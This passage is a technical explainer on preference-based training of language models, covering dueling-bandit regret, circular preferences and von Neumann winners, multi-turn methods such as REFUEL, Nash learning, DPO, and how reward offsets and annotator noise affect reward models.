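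The policy that maximises J chooses each response with probability proportional to π₀(a | x) × e^(r(x, a)/η). If the reference policy gives plain and technical responses equally often and η is 1, the best policy answers a child's prompt plainly 90 per cent of the time and a request for a definition plainly 20 per cent of the time. Staying close to π₀ lowers its reward by about 0.25 per response. If η is 0.5, the best policy answers a child's prompt plainly almost 99 per cent of the time.

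### When the next prompt depends on the last answer

All these calculations assume that half the prompts are of each kind, whatever the learner has shown before. Dudík and colleagues assume more generally that each round's prompt and table are drawn independently of those in every other round. A response then affects the result of its own comparison and what the learner knows, but not which prompts arrive later.

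This is reasonable for single-turn data. A developer can shuffle a list of collected prompts and work through it, and a bad explanation of why the sky is blue does not change the next prompt.

In a conversation the assumption fails, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. If a user asks "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?", the model can answer at once or ask which blood thinner. An annotator who sees only these two responses may prefer the direct answer. But asking first may lead to better advice one turn later, and Lang and colleagues argue that it is very hard to know which response is better without seeing how the conversation continues. The same problem arises with agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. If an agent deletes the wrong file, it has to deal with the missing file in the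 next step.

The usual model for such cases is a Markov decision process. Here, the state at each turn is the transcript so far. The model's response and the user's reply together produce the next state, and the process continues for H turns. A contextual bandit is the special case in which H is 1.

Developers can force a conversation into the bandit format by treating everything before the last response as one long prompt, comparing two versions of that response, and training only on that turn. But as Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regressing the Relative Future*, a different policy wrote the model's side of the earlier turns. In use, the trained model has to continue from its own earlier answers. If it tends to misread the first question, it will face confused or annoyed users in the second turn, and the training transcripts may contain few of them. This mismatch between the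 prompts in training and those in use is a form of covariate shift, and because of it a model can do well on its training transcripts but badly in its own conversations.

### Comparing whole conversations

An alternative is to let the model finish two conversations that start from the same prompt and ask which was better overall. Each conversation is a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and responses. Agnihotri and colleagues define a trajectory's reward as the sum of its steps' rewards and apply the Bradley–Terry model to the difference between the two sums. A clarifying question can then get credit for the good advice it leads to.

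Lang and colleagues compared this with turn-by-turn feedback in simulated lessons. They trained one model with a reward fitted to comparisons of whole conversations and another with a reward fitted to comparisons of single turns, although the judge of single turns was told to consider the effect on the whole conversation. Gemini Ultra's average preference for the model trained on whole conversations was 82 per cent at the 3-billion-parameter size, but only 55 per cent at the smaller size. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the standard of a good lesson used in training, so the figures measure how well each model learned that standard and are not evidence about human students.

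Comparing whole conversations gives the learner only one bit of feedback on many decisions. If one ten-turn conversation beats another, the reason may be a good question in the second turn or a clear explanation in the ninth. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) identifies this as the key difficulty, since the result doesn't directly show which step deserves the credit. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proposes matching similar states in two trajectories and turning the overall preference into several comparisons between steps. This gives the learner more comparisons to learn from, but some steps in a winning trajectory can still be worse than their counterparts in the losing one.

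REFUEL, a method from Gao and colleagues, isolates a single turn instead. The model writes two different responses at that turn, then continues both conversations to the end with a simulated user, and a reward model scores each full conversation. The conversations are identical before the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores, averaged over many continuations, equals the difference in long-run value between the two responses. Each turn is again a duel with the transcript so far as the prompt, but the result now reflects the rest of the conversation too.

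Those consequences depend on how the model behaves in later turns, which changes as it learns. Lang and colleagues also judged single turns by playing both versions of the conversation to the end, but the resulting model did no better than one trained on ordinary turn-level judgments. They suggest that such estimates become biased when the model changes during training. REFUEL generates new conversations with the current model in every iteration, so the model also trains on transcripts containing its own earlier answers.

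Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in long conversations, and its advantage over models trained with single-turn methods was greatest in the later turns, where covariate shift should do the most harm. The 70-billion-parameter model also simulated the user in these tests, and GPT-4 judged the results, so the gain may be smaller with people, whose replies are less predictable.

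## Which policy is best when responses beat one another in a circle?

Without a reward, policies can be judged only by their win rates against one another. Policies can beat one another in a circle, so that every policy loses to some other policy. This can happen even when annotators agree completely about the best response to each prompt.

### A circle that comes from ignoring the prompt

Suppose a model can answer questions about household radiators with one line (a), step-by-step instructions (b), or an explanation of how radiators work (c). Prompts come in three equally common types, and within each type, annotators always rank the three responses in the same order.

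| Type of prompt | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which way do I turn the valve?" | a | b | c |
| "How do I let the air out of a radiator?" | b | c | a |
| "Why does air collect in a radiator?" | c | a | b |

Averaged over all prompts, a beats b two times in three, because it wins on the "which" and "why" questions. Likewise, b beats c and c beats a two times in three. A policy of always giving a therefore loses to always giving c, which loses to always giving b, which loses to always giving a.

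A policy that reads the prompt gives a, b and c to the three types in turn and never loses a comparison. Against the policy that always gives a, it ties on the "which" questions and wins on the rest, so it wins 83 per cent of the time if a tie counts as half a win.

Even a little information about the prompt is enough to beat always a, always b and always c. Suppose a learner can recognise the "which" questions but can't tell the other two types apart. If it answers "which" questions with a and everything else with c, it wins 83 per cent of comparisons with always a, and 67 per cent with always b or always c. It still loses two-thirds of comparisons with the policy that recognises all three types.

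If every prompt has a response that beats all the others, the policy that always picks that response can't lose to any other policy. A circle among policies may then just mean that the policy class is too limited to adapt responses to the prompt. A richer class doesn't remove a circle among responses to the same prompt, which can arise, for example, when annotators with different tastes judge them.

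A reward model that ignores the prompt can't represent the circle. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. If the data contain only comparisons of a with b and of b with c, the fitted reward is 0.69 higher for a than for b, and 0.69 higher for b than for c. The model then predicts that a beats c 80 per cent of the time, but a actually loses to c 67 per cent of the time.

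### Four kinds of winner

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Most early work on dueling bandits assumed that one exists, but the circle has none, so researchers have borrowed other definitions of a winner from voting theory and game theory.

The Borda winner is the option with the highest chance of beating an opponent drawn at random. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the largest number of others. A von Neumann winner is a randomised choice: a set of probabilities w(a) for picking each option a, such that

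Σₐ w(a) P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b,

where P(a, b) is the margin of a over b. In words, an option drawn with these probabilities wins at least half its duels on average against any fixed opponent.

Dudík and colleagues argue for the von Neumann winner partly because of clones, which are identical copies of an option. Suppose someone adds a copy of a, with the same win rates, to the circle. Now c beats two options, a and its copy, while each of the others beats only one. The chance of beating a random opponent rises from 50 to 56 per cent for c and falls to 44 per cent for b.

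| Winner | Original circle | After adding a copy of a |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | None | None |
| Borda | All three tie | c |
| Copeland | All three tie | c |
| Von Neumann | a, b and c with probability 1/3 each | b and c with probability 1/3 each; a and its copy share 1/3 |

Nobody's preferences have changed, yet c is now the only Borda and Copeland winner. The von Neumann winner still gives each kind of response as often as before. Clones matter in practice when the options are policies, because a large class may contain many policies that behave identically.

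Borda and Copeland winners can also lose badly. In a five-option example from Dudík and colleagues, the fourth option beats three of the other four and has the highest Borda score, but it loses to the first option 75 per cent of the time. The von Neumann winner is instead an equal mix of the first three options.

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the Borda winner can be a different response. Suppose a beats both b and c 51 per cent of the time, and b beats c 99 per cent of the time. Then a is the Condorcet winner, but b is the Borda winner because it wins 74 per cent of its duels with random opponents, while a wins only 51 per cent. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is always the Copeland winner and the only von Neumann winner.

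### Policies as options

To bring in the prompt, Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as a single option and imagine duels between policies. For two policies π and ρ, they define

M(π, ρ) = the average of P(π(x), ρ(x)) over prompts x and their hidden preference tables.

To compare policies π and ρ, we draw a prompt at random, let each policy respond, and hold an ordinary duel between the two responses. M(π, ρ) is the expected margin of π over ρ. The table below gives the margins for the radiator example, with each entry showing the row policy's margin over the column policy.

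| | Always a | Always b | Always c | Reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Always b | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Always c | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Reads the prompt | +2/3 | +2/3 | +2/3 | 0 |

If the class contains only the first three policies, the von Neumann winner picks one of them at random for each prompt. If it contains all four, the policy that reads the prompt is the Condorcet winner and therefore the von Neumann winner.

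A von Neumann winner exists for every such table. To see why, suppose two players each choose a policy in secret, perhaps at random, and the first player scores the margin M(π, ρ) while the second tries to keep that score low. John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives this game a value v. The first player has a randomised choice that scores at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has one that keeps the first player's average score at or below v whatever the first does. Both players choose from the same policies, and swapping their choices only changes the sign of the margin, so neither has an advantage and v must be zero. The first player's randomised choice therefore scores at least zero on average against every policy, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

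The randomness is not much of a problem for a language model, which samples its responses anyway. The guarantee covers only opponents in the class, which is a more serious limitation. For example, the random mix of always a, always b and always c ties with each of them but loses 83 per cent of its duels with the policy that reads the prompt. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, so a von Neumann winner may do poorly on a rare type of prompt if it does well enough on others.

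### How often circles occurred among search rankers

Dudík and colleagues tested how common the problem is using 136 rankers (rules for ordering search results) from Microsoft's MSLR dataset. They drew random subsets of the rankers, simulated clicks from users looking for general information on a broad topic, and computed the margin for every pair. The chance that a subset had a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subset grew.

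In more than a million of these preference tables, the von Neumann winner never spread its probability over more than five options. In theory it could cover every option, which would make it awkward to use. It covered one or three options in the vast majority of tables, and five in fewer than 0.03 per cent. It also included at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9 per cent of tables, so in practice the two definitions mostly agreed.

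The users were simulated. The test also compared whole rankers without letting a policy choose between them for each query, so some of the circles may have come from pooling queries, as in the radiator example. Dudík and colleagues expect a Condorcet winner to be even less likely in a large and varied class of policies. But if the class includes a policy that picks a clear winner for every query, that policy is a Condorcet winner.

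### Regret against a policy or against the best reply

An algorithm that looks for such a winner needs a measure of regret that doesn't depend on a single best option. Dudík and colleagues use what later work calls policy regret. If the learner shows responses aₜ and bₜ in round t, its policy regret after T rounds is

max over π in Π of ½ Σₜ [Pₜ(π(xₜ), aₜ) + Pₜ(π(xₜ), bₜ)],

where Π is the policy class and Pₜ the hidden table of that round. The opponent is the one policy that, with hindsight, would have beaten the learner's responses by the most.

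Saha and Krishnamurthy introduced a stricter measure, best-response regret, in which the opponent may choose a new response in every round, knowing the average preference table for the prompt and the probabilities with which the learner picks its responses. The opponent is not limited to a policy class.

Suppose a learner answers every radiator question with a random draw from a, b and c. If the class contains only the three constant policies, the learner's policy regret stays near zero on average, because none of them beats the random draw. Its best-response regret is 2/3 per round, or 667 after a thousand rounds, because an opponent can give the best response for each prompt's type. If the class also includes the policy that chooses by prompt type, the learner's policy regret rises to 667 too.

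In best-response regret, the opponent's reply can depend on the learner's probabilities but not on the actual draw. This matters when the responses to a single prompt form a circle. Suppose a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a. If the opponent could see the learner's two chosen responses before replying, it could always achieve a margin of at least 1/2. Against a and b, for example, it would play a, which ties with one and beats the other. The learner's regret would then be at least 500 over a thousand rounds, whatever policy it used. If the opponent must reply before the draw, the learner can achieve zero regret by mixing the three responses equally.

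Saha and Krishnamurthy proved that best-response regret is, up to a small term, an upper bound on policy regret, so an algorithm that keeps best-response regret low also keeps policy regret low. Without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee that best-response regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, although low policy regret is always achievable in principle.

### Two learners that spar

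SparringEXP4.P, the first of three algorithms in Dudík and colleagues' work, learns by having two copies of Exp4.P play the two-player game against each other. Exp4.P is an existing bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy and gradually favours policies whose recommendations have done well. Both copies read the prompt, and each picks one response. The copy whose response wins the duel receives +1 and the other receives −1. Because both copies keep improving, neither can do well for long by relying on a response that the other has learned to beat.

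With K responses per prompt, the policy regret is at most of the order of √(KT ln|Π|), where |Π| is the number of policies. This bound needs no assumption about rewards, order or realizability, and it holds even if an adversary picks the prompts and preference tables. No algorithm can improve on √T growth in the worst case, even when a Condorcet winner exists. The bound for Interleaved Filter grows only as log T, but it also contains 1/ε, so unlike a √T bound it becomes useless when the two leading options are almost equal.

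SparringEXP4.P's memory use is a problem because it needs a weight for each policy. With 20 types of prompt and three responses, there are 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion. Doubling the types to 40 raises the regret bound by only 41 per cent, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, but the number of weights increases to about 12 billion billion. A language model with billions of adjustable parameters defines a far larger class of policies.

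### Searching the class without listing it

Dudík and colleagues' other two algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, use a classification oracle instead of the list of weights. The oracle is a subroutine that takes a set of prompts, with a loss for each response to each prompt, and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Ordinary classification software can do roughly this without checking policies one by one.

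Both algorithms begin with m rounds of random exploration. In each round, the learner picks one of the K² ordered pairs at random, records +K² for a win or −K² for a loss, and enters zero for every other pair. With three responses, for example, a win counts as +9. A single record is a very poor estimate of the table, but the entries are correct on average because each pair is picked with probability 1/K². The same records give an estimate of M(π, ρ) for any two policies, including policies that never took part in a duel. The algorithms then solve the estimated game by calling the oracle many times, and use the resulting mix of policies for all remaining rounds.

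This exploration adds at most m to the regret. Each later round adds an amount on the order of 1/√m because the estimates are imperfect, for a total of about T/√m. The sum is smallest when m is on the order of T^(2/3), so the regret is also of that order. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. The number of oracle calls grows as T^(4/3), or 100 million for a million rounds, before counting the factor for the number of responses. Dudík and colleagues point out that the methods still suit companies whose systems can't update the learner after every click, because the exploration follows a fixed plan.

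### Predicting the table for each prompt

Dudík and colleagues thus left open whether one algorithm could achieve √T regret with manageable computation. Saha and Krishnamurthy found one, MinMaxDB, by assuming realizability. It learns to predict the preference table for any prompt, using a function from a class F.

For each prompt, MinMaxDB asks the fitted function for a table Ŷ of predicted margins. It then looks for probabilities p over the K responses that satisfy, for every response i,

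Σ_b Ŷ[i, b] p[b] + 2/(γ p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ.

The sum is the predicted margin of response i over the learner's own mix, and it must be small for every response. The other term on the left grows as p[i] shrinks, which forces the learner to keep trying every response occasionally. A larger constant γ means less exploration.

Suppose the learner in the radiator example already predicts correctly that, for a "which" question, a always beats b and c, and b always beats c. With γ = 100, probabilities of 95, 3 and 2 per cent for a, b and c satisfy the condition. If the prediction is wrong and c is the best response, the learner will find out from the occasional duels that include c. MinMaxDB draws both responses independently from p, observes the duel, and passes the result to the regression method that fits the function.

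For a finite class F, the best-response regret is at most on the order of √(KT log|F|). Saha and Krishnamurthy proved that suitable probabilities always exist, and a computer can find them in time polynomial in K. This is practical for a short list of responses but not for all the texts a language model could write.

MinMaxDB also needs an online regression method that predicts each result before it arrives and does nearly as well as the best function in F on any sequence of prompts and pairs. These methods exist for simple functions, such as linear ones, but usually not for complex ones. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, replaced online regression with offline regression, which fits a function to a batch of past data, as developers do when they train a reward model.

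For a finite set of K responses, Saha and Schapire, in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, give a best-response regret of order K√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its dependence on K is worse than MinMaxDB's by a factor of √K, which is ten for a hundred responses. For continuous sets of actions, they give regret of order √(dT), where d is a dimension, but *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) points out that this version assumes an objective linear in the actions. In Saha and Schapire's experiments, their method had significantly lower regret than earlier ones.

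| Algorithm | What it needs | Regret, without constants and minor factors |
|---|---|---|
| SparringEXP4.P | A weight for every policy | Policy regret √(KT ln\|Π\|) |
| SparringFPL and ProjectedGD | Independently drawn rounds and a classification oracle | Policy regret K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln\|Π\|)^(1/3) |
| MinMaxDB | Realizability and online regression | Best-response regret √(KT log\|F\|) |
| Saha and Schapire | A function from prompts to preference tables, fitted by offline regression | Best-response regret K√T |

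### What is known without realizability

If the true preference table may not be among the functions the learner can fit, the choice is again between SparringEXP4.P, which needs an impractical amount of memory, and the oracle methods, which have higher regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy explained why the usual approach fails in this case and left finding a practical algorithm with √T regret as an open problem.

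Saha and Krishnamurthy's explanation uses three options: a favourite, a dud and a rival. The favourite beats the dud every time and ties with the rival, but the dud beats the rival by a tiny margin ε. The learner can avoid all regret by always playing the favourite. But the proofs for efficient algorithms for ordinary contextual bandits, where the learner sees a reward for one action, require accurate estimates of every policy's regret. The rival's regret here is ε, and to estimate ε the learner must duel the rival with the dud. Each such duel adds regret, because the favourite would have beaten the dud for certain. Saha and Krishnamurthy showed that the number of duels needed for sufficient accuracy is proportional to T, so the learner's regret is too. They call this a somewhat weak form of hardness, because it rules out one kind of proof but other algorithms might still work.

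*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits in which an adversary sets the losses. With an offline oracle and a supply of sample contexts, the algorithm achieves regret of order √(KT log N) for N policies, up to a logarithmic factor. Two copies of such an algorithm could perhaps spar as the copies of Exp4.P do, but the theorem doesn't cover duels, and a proof would have to deal with an opponent that adapts to the learner.

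### Training a language model to win the game

Researchers on language models have taken up the same goal under the name Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If two copies of a policy are in a Nash equilibrium when they play the preference game, that policy is a von Neumann winner, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes.

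*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which one people prefer. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, which makes the equilibrium unique. The training method, Nash-MD, sets the current policy against a geometric mixture of itself and π₀, rather than an exact copy of itself. If the current policy gives a plain answer 90 per cent of the time and π₀ does so 50 per cent of the time, an equally weighted mixture does so 75 per cent of the time. For policies stored as tables of probabilities, the final policy converges to the equilibrium. The experiments with neural networks used text summarisation.

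Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), uses the symmetry of the game to train only one policy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. If a response beats three of the other four, its reward is 0.75. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can use this number as a reward, but the number depends on the other responses, so it changes as the policy changes.

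That dependence can make plain self-play unstable. Suppose a policy faces the radiator circle without reading the prompt and gives a 60 per cent of the time, and b and c 20 per cent each. Against the policy's own responses, a wins 50 per cent of the time, b 43 and c 57, so training shifts the policy towards c. Once c is common, b wins most often, and once b is common, a does. The policy can keep circling the equal mix. Its average over time may be close to the equilibrium, but developers usually release the model from the end of training. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible limit to the stability of a simple self-play method and developed a stabilised one, with a guarantee for the final policy. It also describes a more practical version, Nash Prox, and applies the method to language models.

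### A preference model with room for circles

The theory of these methods needs some structure for the preference table, just as reward-based theory uses the Bradley–Terry model. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each prompt–response pair by a list of d numbers, φ(x, a), and set

p(a beats b | x) = μ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b)).

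Here μ, like σ, turns a number into a probability, and Θ is an unknown d-by-d matrix that changes sign when transposed. Therefore, if a has a 67 per cent chance of beating b, b has a 33 per cent chance of beating a.

Two numbers per response are enough to reproduce the pooled circle. Suppose a, b and c are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each response's two numbers are its coordinates. With a suitable Θ, the quantity inside μ is then 0.8 times the sine of the angle from one response to the other. The turns from a to b, b to c and c to a are all 120 degrees in the same direction, so each gives a win probability of 67 per cent. The model can also represent ordinary rewards, because the quantity inside μ reduces to a difference between rewards if one of the two numbers is the same for every response.

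Lee and colleagues studied training with a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme. They proved that a policy fitted to an estimate of Θ falls short of the equilibrium by an amount proportional to the square of the estimation error. Regret therefore grows no faster than (log T)², whereas earlier proofs of such slow growth applied mainly to the KL penalty. This regret is measured for only one of the two policies in each duel, the one a developer would deploy. The theorem requires that the available responses vary enough to reveal every part of Θ, and its bound contains d⁴, which is 100 million for 100 features.

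### When a reward model is good enough

In the work described so far, the clearest gain over reward-based training came in Lang and colleagues' simulated lessons. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that SPO handled circular and noisy preferences better than earlier methods, in theory and in experiments. Neither result shows that circular preferences among people account for the gains on ordinary prompts. Lang and colleagues' method also did better in the car-selling task, where a true reward ruled out circular preferences.

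A reward model is also simpler to use. It can rank eight responses with eight scores, whereas a preference model needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair. It also gives the policy a fixed target during training, so the policy doesn't keep cycling as its own responses change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that reward-style models often simplify the mathematics, but calls the order they impose on preferences a "decisive disadvantage" because real preferences may be circular.

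The size of the disadvantage depends on which circles remain once the model reads the prompt. In the radiator example none do, and a reward model that reads the prompt would rank the responses correctly every time. Where a circle remains, the disadvantage depends on how often each response beats the next. If that is 52 per cent of the time, a policy that always gives the same response loses at most 52 per cent of its duels with the others. If it is 90 per cent, some other response beats the policy's choice nine times in ten, and choosing among the responses with equal probability would be much safer.

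A developer can look for such circles by collecting comparisons of all three pairs under the same prompt. About 35 comparisons of a pair are enough to distinguish a 67–33 split from an even one at 95 per cent confidence, and a 90–10 split takes fewer. A 52–48 split takes about 2,400, but missing a circle that weak would make the policy only slightly worse.

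## What do comparisons under a single prompt leave unknown?

Even when annotators' preferences follow a reward exactly, comparisons between responses to the same prompt reveal only part of that reward. Suppose two responses to a prompt have rewards 2 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better one wins with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73 per cent. If the rewards are 102 and 101, the probability is the same, because the difference is still 1. No number of comparisons between these responses can show which pair of rewards is right.

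### An unknown amount for every prompt

The same is true of any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, because it cancels in the difference:

[r(x, a) + f(x)] − [r(x, b) + f(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that rewards that differ only by such a shift give exactly the same Bradley–Terry probabilities. They therefore have the same training loss, and the data give no reason to choose between them.

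The comparisons determine the ranking of the responses to each prompt and the gaps between their rewards. Regret depends only on these gaps, so it can be computed. But the comparisons can't show whether the model answers one prompt better than another. If the rewards are 2 and 1 for a question about ibuprofen and 102 and 101 for a question about cinnamon, swapping the two pairs of numbers fits the data equally well. Each prompt x has its own unknown offset f(x) added to its rewards, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 offsets unknown.

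A reward model still has to give every response a score, and these scores can vary between prompts in ways that human ratings don't. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this on HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in scores from six public reward models, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same responses.

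### Why the best policy doesn't depend on it

Developers usually maximise the objective that Xiong and colleagues used, average reward minus a KL penalty. Most work on language models writes the size of the penalty as β instead of η. For a single prompt x, the objective is

Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) − β KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σₐ π(a | x) ln[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)].

Written out in full, the policy that maximises it is

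π*(a | x) = π₀(a | x) e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σₐ π₀(a | x) e^(r(x, a)/β).

Z(x) is a normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x, a) = β ln[π*(a | x)/π₀(a | x)] + β ln Z(x).

If we substitute this expression for the reward, the objective becomes β ln Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

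Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each term e^(r(x, a)/β), and therefore Z(x), by e^(f(x)/β), so π* doesn't change. For example, suppose β is 1 and π₀ gives two responses equally often. The best policy gives the better response 73 per cent of the time whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Only ln Z(x) changes, from about 1.6 to 101.6.

Rafailov and colleagues used a similar cancellation to train language models without a separate reward model, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, puts the expression for r(x, a) into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses have the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference:

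p(a beats b | x) = σ(β ln[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)] − β ln[π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)]).

Training then adjusts π until the formula gives high probability to the annotators' choices. Avoiding Z(x) saves a great deal of computation, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. For each comparison, DPO needs only the probabilities of two responses under two models.

The normalising term cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a single response, the term stays in the equation and the learner has to estimate it, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains.

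DPO also leaves the quality of a prompt's responses unknown. Its implicit reward for a response is β ln[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)]. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, whether the true rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. A developer therefore can't use the implicit rewards to find prompts the model handles badly.

### Choosing between prompts

Adding an offset f(x) to the reward changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, as long as every policy faces the same prompts. The offset therefore can't change which policy in a class is best, even if no policy in the class gives the best response to every prompt. But in a conversation, the model's answer affects the next prompt. If each turn has its own reward, a wrong offset can make the model steer users towards prompts where the offset makes the reward too high.

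The offset also matters when a developer compares responses to different prompts, for example to choose which to keep as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with 378 prompts from the original HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30 per cent of responses that a reward model scored highest, regardless of prompt. These responses had an average rating of between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice.

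For each prompt, the researchers then averaged the reward model's scores for a separate set of responses and subtracted that average from the prompt's scores. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the responses kept fell by 0.07 to 0.33. The raw scores therefore contained some useful information about differences between prompts, even for the three models whose developers had trained them on comparisons. The comparisons can't have determined the offsets, so the information must have come from how the network generalises. For example, a network that gives higher scores to clear writing within a prompt may also give higher scores to prompts whose responses are all clear.

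Ratings can supply the missing information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained with this term selected responses rated 0.118 points higher, but were slightly worse at ranking responses within a prompt (75.3 against 76.1 per cent correct). A benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would therefore have given the higher score to the worse model for this task.

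Better selection may not lead to a better language model, though. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained some language models on data chosen with the raw scores and others on data chosen with the adjusted scores. Evaluations by two judge models showed no difference between the results.

### Noise that looks like a small gap

Annotators can easily tell which of two emails is more polite, but they may have to guess which of two tax calculations is right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe a version of the model that allows for such differences. Each response's apparent quality is its reward plus a random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale s, then

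p(a beats b | x) = σ((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/s).

The usual Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1. This is harmless if s is the same for every prompt, because it only changes the unit of reward. Suppose instead that s is 1 for emails and 4 for tax questions, and that the better response has a reward 2 higher in both cases. The better email wins σ(2), or 88 per cent, of its comparisons, while the better tax answer wins σ(2/4), or 62 per cent. A reward model fitted with s = 1 for every prompt will estimate the gap between the tax answers as 0.5 instead of 2.

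More annotations would make the 62 per cent more precise but would not show whether it comes from a small gap or a noisy judgment. More responses to the same prompt would not help either, because the noise shrinks all their gaps by the same factor.

The error does not change how the responses to each prompt are ranked, so a policy that picks the best response to each prompt is unaffected, given enough data. It matters when training includes a KL penalty. If β = 1 and the reference policy π₀ gives both answers equal probability, the model should give the better tax answer 88 per cent of the time but will give it only 62 per cent of the time. It stays too close to π₀ on the prompts that annotators found hard to judge.

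The error can also reverse a decision when a policy must give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. Suppose a developer must set one default length for both emails and answers to tax questions, and the two requests are equally common. Short emails are better than long ones by 1, and long tax answers are better than short ones by 2.

| | Emails | Tax questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
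| True advantage of long responses | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Scale of the noise, s | 1 | 4 | |
| Share of comparisons that long responses win | 27% | 62% | |
| Advantage fitted with s = 1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

Long responses are better on average, but the fitted rewards are higher for short ones. Adding f(x) to the rewards cannot cause this mistake, because it changes the rewards of long and short responses to the same prompt by the same amount.

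### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators can provide information about the offsets by comparing response a to prompt x with response b to another prompt x′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wins with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x′, b)), and this difference includes f(x) − f(x′). If a wins 73 per cent of the time, its reward is 1 higher than b's. Once such comparisons connect all the prompts, the only remaining unknown is a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect any choice.

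These comparisons could in principle also correct for noise. Suppose a tax answer ties with an email whose reward is 3, and a worse tax answer ties with an email whose reward is 1. The tax answers then differ in reward by 2, even if the better one wins only 62 per cent of their direct comparisons. This works if errors are equally likely in either direction, because noise then doesn't change which responses tie.

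Sun and colleagues give a different argument for comparing across prompts. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick the better response about 67 per cent of the time if the gaps in reward have a standard deviation of 1, and about 78 per cent if it is 2. Sun and colleagues proved that, on average, labels are at least as accurate across prompts as within them if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak and accuracy rises with the gap at a decreasing rate. However, when the gap is so large that the result is nearly certain, a comparison reveals little about the gap's size (saturation).

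One study compared reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt with reward models trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts. It used two public sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and six language models to write the responses. In each setting, the reward models were trained on 40,000 comparisons. Each reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for each new prompt. The reward models trained across prompts picked better responses.

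The advantage of comparing across prompts depended on how similar the responses to each prompt were. When each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. When each pair consisted of the best and worst responses, the advantage shrank, but cross-prompt comparisons did no evident harm. Randomly chosen pairs differed about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data would benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

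Another reward model, rather than a person, served as the annotator in these experiments, and it compared responses to different prompts by their scores. If its developers had trained it only on comparisons within prompts, its own offsets would be arbitrary, which would make its comparisons across prompts partly arbitrary too. The theorem also assumes that an annotator is equally good at comparisons within and across prompts when the gap in reward is the same.

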